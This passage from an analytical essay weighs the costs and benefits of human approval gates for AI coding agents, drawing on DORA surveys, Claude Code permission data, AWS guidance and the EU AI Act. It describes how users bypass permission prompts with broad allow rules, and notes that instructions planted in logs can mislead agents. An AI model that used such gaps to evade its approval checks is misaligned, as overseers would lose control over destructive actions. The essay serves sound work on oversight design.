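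Poor performance could also be the cause of approval boards, since DORA notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. Old systems and strict regulation could produce both. Survey correlations therefore cannot establish DORA's conclusion that adding approvals after a failure "will make things worse".

DORA agrees with the principle behind maker-checker approval, that nobody should control a change from start to finish. It recommends that a teammate review each change during development, with automated tests to catch what the teammate misses. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* also recommends extra scrutiny for high-risk changes, and warns that people far removed from a change might not understand its implications. Its evidence against distant committees that treat every change alike has little bearing on whether a knowledgeable colleague should review the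 occasional deletion of a database.

That guidance still relies on the 2019 survey for its claims about external approval. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 responses, found that people who relied more on AI reported faster delivery but less stable software. A year earlier, DORA had found that more AI use was associated with slower delivery. The 2025 survey collected responses at only one point in time, so it cannot show that AI caused the faster delivery or the instability. Also, 61% of its respondents had never used AI in agent mode.

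The same survey sorted respondents into seven types of team. About 17% were in teams "constrained by process", which had stable systems but inefficient procedures and high burnout. Another 15% were in teams that also released slowly but had stable systems, good products and little burnout. DORA did not measure how much approvals contributed to either group's experience.

DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) predicts that productivity will fall temporarily when organisations adopt AI, partly because of a "verification tax", the extra time people spend checking AI output. Another reason, according to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった?」 コーディング/開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), is that testing and change approval become bottlenecks when developers produce code much faster. DORA's report also models the financial return on AI, but warns readers to treat those calculations as a "high-uncertainty estimate"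 (quoted in InfoQ, 2026). Half of the developers in an Atlassian survey spend at least four hours a week managing AI output, according to ITPro's *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’*.

An approver can become a bottleneck well before she runs out of working hours. Suppose requests arrive at random and reviews take ten minutes on average. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait before she starts a review of about ten minutes if she is busy half the time, but about 90 minutes if she is busy 90% of the time.

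### How people avoid prompts

An approval prompt adds no safety once a user has switched it off. In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, according to Anthropic. Of the active command-line users, 49.5% had written their own rule to let some shell commands run without a prompt. 62% of users had used the mode that skips checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

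Many of the rules permitted much more than they seemed to. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. A Python program can delete files, read passwords and start other programs, so a user who permanently allows Python has allowed almost everything her account can do. Wang and colleagues observe that such permissions only widen. A user clicks "always allow" when a prompt annoys her, and nothing later leads her to reconsider.

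Some of these sessions may have been safe, for example because they ran on a disposable machine, and Anthropic does not count those separately. Still, skipping prompts reduces the protection they give overall. If dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions, and users caught 13.6% of them in the three quarters of sessions with prompts, as the testers did, they would catch about 10% overall. Commands that users' own rules let through would lower that figure further.

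An approval gate on the server is harder to avoid because the user cannot turn it off. People can still bypass it by keeping standing access or declaring an emergency. At some firms in the FCA's sample, emergency changes made up almost 20% of all changes, compared with 3–5% overall. The FCA linked emergency changes to old technology, so the figure does not prove that engineers were evading approval. But if a company's emergency changes rise sharply just after it tightens its approval rules, its engineers are probably avoiding the rules.

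### What interruptions cost

Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. If approval prompts accounted for the entire gap, everyone else would be shipping about a fifth fewer pull requests than they could without the prompts.

They probably account for less. Users chose whether to adopt auto mode, and those who did may already have been the heaviest users of agents or had work that suits long unattended runs. Pull requests are also a poor measure of output, since a person may have to review them and may throw them away. Anthropic could measure the effect properly by assigning the mode at random.

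*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product site, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. The figure covers all Claude Code usage, but it measures interruptions, which auto mode exists to remove, not finished work.

Both comparisons are with a system that prompts people to approve commands all day. A company can drop most of those prompts and keep a few. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro, built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack.

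### When is an approval worth its cost?

A company should require approval for an action when:

**probability of harm × catch rate × loss > cost of review + cost of delay + cost of wrongful refusals**

The left side is the loss an approver can be expected to prevent. The probability is the chance that a given request is harmful, and the loss is what the harm would cost after any recovery from backups. The company pays the costs on the right side for every request of that kind, including harmless ones.

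These two illustrative cases use invented probabilities and losses. The catch rates come from Anthropic's testers (13.6%) and the people in Yan's experiment who answered every prompt (60%).

| | Deleting a production database table | Clearing temporary files on a test server |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Loss | $500,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss without approval | $250 | 4 cents |
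| Value of approval at a 13.6% catch rate | $34 | About half a cent |
| Value of approval at a 60% catch rate | $150 | About 2 cents |

Suppose a review takes ten minutes of a $100-an-hour engineer's time, or about $17. Add $15 for the delay and $5 for the occasional wrongful refusal, and each request costs $37. Requiring approval for the database deletion would then save slightly less than it costs if the approver is as inattentive as the testers, but four times its cost at a 60% catch rate. Improving the approval page would therefore help a company in this position more than debating whether to require approval.

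Requiring approval for the temporary files isn't worthwhile. Even a perfect approver would save only four cents per request, which pays for less than a second and a half of her time.

Needless requests may also make the important approvals less effective. The testers' catch rate fell from 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts. If fatigue caused the whole drop, 50 or more trivial prompts would cut the value of requiring approval for the database deletion from about $42 to about $12.

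The probability of harm is the least certain number in the formula, because nobody has published good accident rates for agents. A company can instead calculate how high that probability must be for approval to be worth its cost. If a harmful action would cost $500,000, reviewers catch 60% of harmful requests, and each review costs $37, approval saves money when more than about one request in 8,000 is harmful. Engineers who can't estimate the exact probability may still agree on whether it is above or below that threshold.

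Other safeguards make approval less valuable. If the database keeps deleted tables for 48 hours, the loss from a mistaken deletion might fall from $500,000 to $2,000, and approval at a 60% catch rate would be worth only 60 cents per request. If an automated checker has already stopped 89% of harmful deletions, a person who catches 60% of the rest is worth about $16 per request, which is less than the $37 cost of approval. But the automated checker may be much worse at catching some mistakes, such as deleting a table that the user wrongly believes nobody needs, and human approval keeps most of its value in those cases.

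The formula also treats a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing $500,000 as equal to a guaranteed loss of $250. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost $500,000 should be willing to pay more than $250 to avoid that risk. The company should also count other people's losses, such as those of PocketOS's customers.

### Outages and teams of one

Delay is usually the least expensive part of an approval, but it can become the most expensive when a system is down. Suppose a shop loses $200 in sales for every minute its website is offline, and an approver needs 15 minutes to wake up and log in. The wait costs $3,000, which is 20 times the value of requiring approval for the database deletion at a 60% catch rate. At that same catch rate, the wait is justified only if the repair has at least a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $500,000 loss.

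Some repairs do carry that much risk. Deleting and rebuilding a database at three in the morning, when the engineer is tired, might easily exceed that level, but restarting a server or returning to yesterday's version of the software would not. It makes sense to approve reversible repairs in advance, for agents as well as people, and to keep requiring approval for destructive ones, even during an outage. A second engineer on call who can answer within two minutes would cut the cost of waiting to $400. DORA suggests making the ordinary process fast enough to use in an emergency, which also removes a reason to declare an emergency.

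Many small companies have only one administrator. If they require an independent approver, either the work stops or the administrator finds a colleague who approves whatever she sends. A colleague who cannot judge the requests adds delay without catching anything.

The administrator can still check what her agent proposes, but nobody checks her. Delayed deletion protects against her own mistakes better than a nominal approver does, because it gives her two days to notice that something is missing. She can also ask a colleague who knows the data but not the servers, such as the shop's accountant. For the few actions that could destroy the company, such as deleting its last backup, she could pay an outside contractor to check them. She could also keep a backup with a provider that refuses to delete it before a fixed date, whoever asks.

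### A policy for a small server fleet

A company with 12 servers, three administrators and an AI agent for routine maintenance could let the agent act without approval when an action affects only one server and someone can quickly undo it. If the action is hard to undo or has wider effects, an administrator who did not launch the agent would have to approve it. Two people would have to approve any action that weakens another safeguard.

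| Action | Approval | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs or check free disk space | Automatic | Nothing changes |
| Restart one web server | Automatic | The other servers take over for a minute |
| Install an update on a test server | Automatic | An administrator can rebuild the server |
| Install the same update on all 12 servers | One independent human | A fault would affect every server |
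| Send customer data to another company | One independent human | Nobody can take the data back |
| Delete a production database table | One independent human | A backup may not contain the latest records |
| Give an account administrative rights | Two humans | The account could then bypass the approval gate |
| Turn off logging or change the approval gate | Two humans | Later mistakes and attacks would be harder to detect or stop |
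| Delete backups | Two humans | Later mistakes could become permanent |

The criteria correspond to the loss in the formula. An action that someone can undo causes less loss when it goes wrong, while one that affects 12 servers may cause 12 times as much loss as one that affects a single server. Deleting a backup may do no visible damage at first, but it raises the loss from every later accident.

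A second approver adds less than the first. In the earlier example, where each checker caught 60% of harmful changes, an independent second checker caught another 24 of every 100, but only nine more if the two shared many blind spots. For the $500,000 deletion, the second approval is therefore worth between $22 and $60, and it costs $37. If the possible loss were $5 million, it would be worth at least $220 even with the shared blind spots. This is why the policy requires two approvers only for actions that could turn a recoverable accident into a permanent one.

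Two-person approval is also awkward in a team of three. If one administrator launched the agent, both of the others have to approve its request, and either one's absence can block it. Actions that need two approvals should therefore be rare and seldom urgent. For example, the agent doesn't need to ask every week to delete old backups. Two administrators can give one-time approval to a simple program that deletes backups after 90 days, so the agent never needs permission to delete them.

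Actions that run without approval still need limits. Logs can contain passwords, and an attacker can plant instructions in them, so an agent that reads logs should be restricted in where it can send data. The server should also limit how often an agent can restart services, because restarting all 12 web servers in turn every minute would cause harm, even though restarting one would not.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions a week, of which 13 need one approval and two need two approvals. At ten minutes each, those 17 reviews would take the administrators a little under three hours a week. If they instead reviewed all 1,000 actions for 33 seconds each, the median time with the most informative screen in the ledger study, they would spend more than nine hours and give the dangerous requests much less attention.

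### How this compares with AWS's guidance and other teams' practice

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends letting agents read without approval, having one reviewer approve low-risk changes, and using stricter approval for financial transactions, data deletion and messages to outsiders. The stricter approval can still come from one reviewer, depending on the company's policy.

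The main difference is in the low-risk changes, which the policy above leaves to the agent. Requiring a reviewer for each one is hard to reconcile with AWS's own warning that too many reviews lead to rubber-stamping. AWS does allow a reviewer to approve a narrow type of operation once, such as restarting one named server, so that the agent can repeat it without asking. It advises against approvals that don't limit the details of the operation, which would include the rules that let Claude Code run any Python program.

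AWS also recommends using fixed rules, rather than a language model, to determine which actions need approval, because planted instructions could mislead a model. The rules can depend on circumstances as well as the type of action. For example, they could require approval for a deletion at an unusual hour, or for the tenth deletion in a minute, but not for a single deletion at noon.

AWS's guidance says reviewers should see the agent's reasoning along with the proposed action and its possible consequences. This is questionable because the reasoning could prime reviewers, as in the nurses' checks. It would be safer to show the facts before the reasoning.

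UT Austin's stricter rule for deleting data, which requires two people or an emergency procedure, would be sensible for a table with no backup. The lecture also has a tier that the policy above lacks. For shared but reversible work, such as a draft pull request, the agent goes ahead and notifies people. Notification adds less friction than approval and suits actions that someone can still undo an hour later, as long as there are few enough messages that people read them.

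Some teams that use auto mode for most of their work still review production changes by hand. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and verifies each tool call himself when a session can change production infrastructure. Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands outright, including ones that delete a folder and everything in it.

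Kunsman launches the agent himself, so he is not an independent checker, and reviewing every call in a session could tire him. But his sessions last only about 20 minutes, which may help him stay alert. Under the policy above, he would review fewer actions and a colleague would review the riskiest ones.

Engineers at two of the companies also make an exception for messages to other people. Zhou reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and Evan Magnussen of the healthcare company Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. A bad message doesn't damage a server, but the sender can't take it back once someone has read it. Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode, so their examples show what some careful engineers do, but not how common the practice is.

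### Where EU law requires two people

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires two-person approval for one use of AI, remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies a person by comparing, for example, a face on camera with a database. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner.

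The decision formula helps explain why a legislature would impose this requirement. Most of the harm from a false match, such as a wrongful arrest, usually falls on someone other than the organisation that pays for the review, so the organisation has too little reason to check on its own. The same argument applies to a company whose agent manages its customers' data, although Article 14(5) does not cover server administration.

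The Act allows a fairly light procedure. Under an explanatory recital, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and it could be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically. The recital does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer, and seeing it could make the second check much less independent. Article 14(5) also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, so some of the uses with the most serious consequences could be exempt.

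The requirement will apply to biometric identification from 2 December 2027. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).
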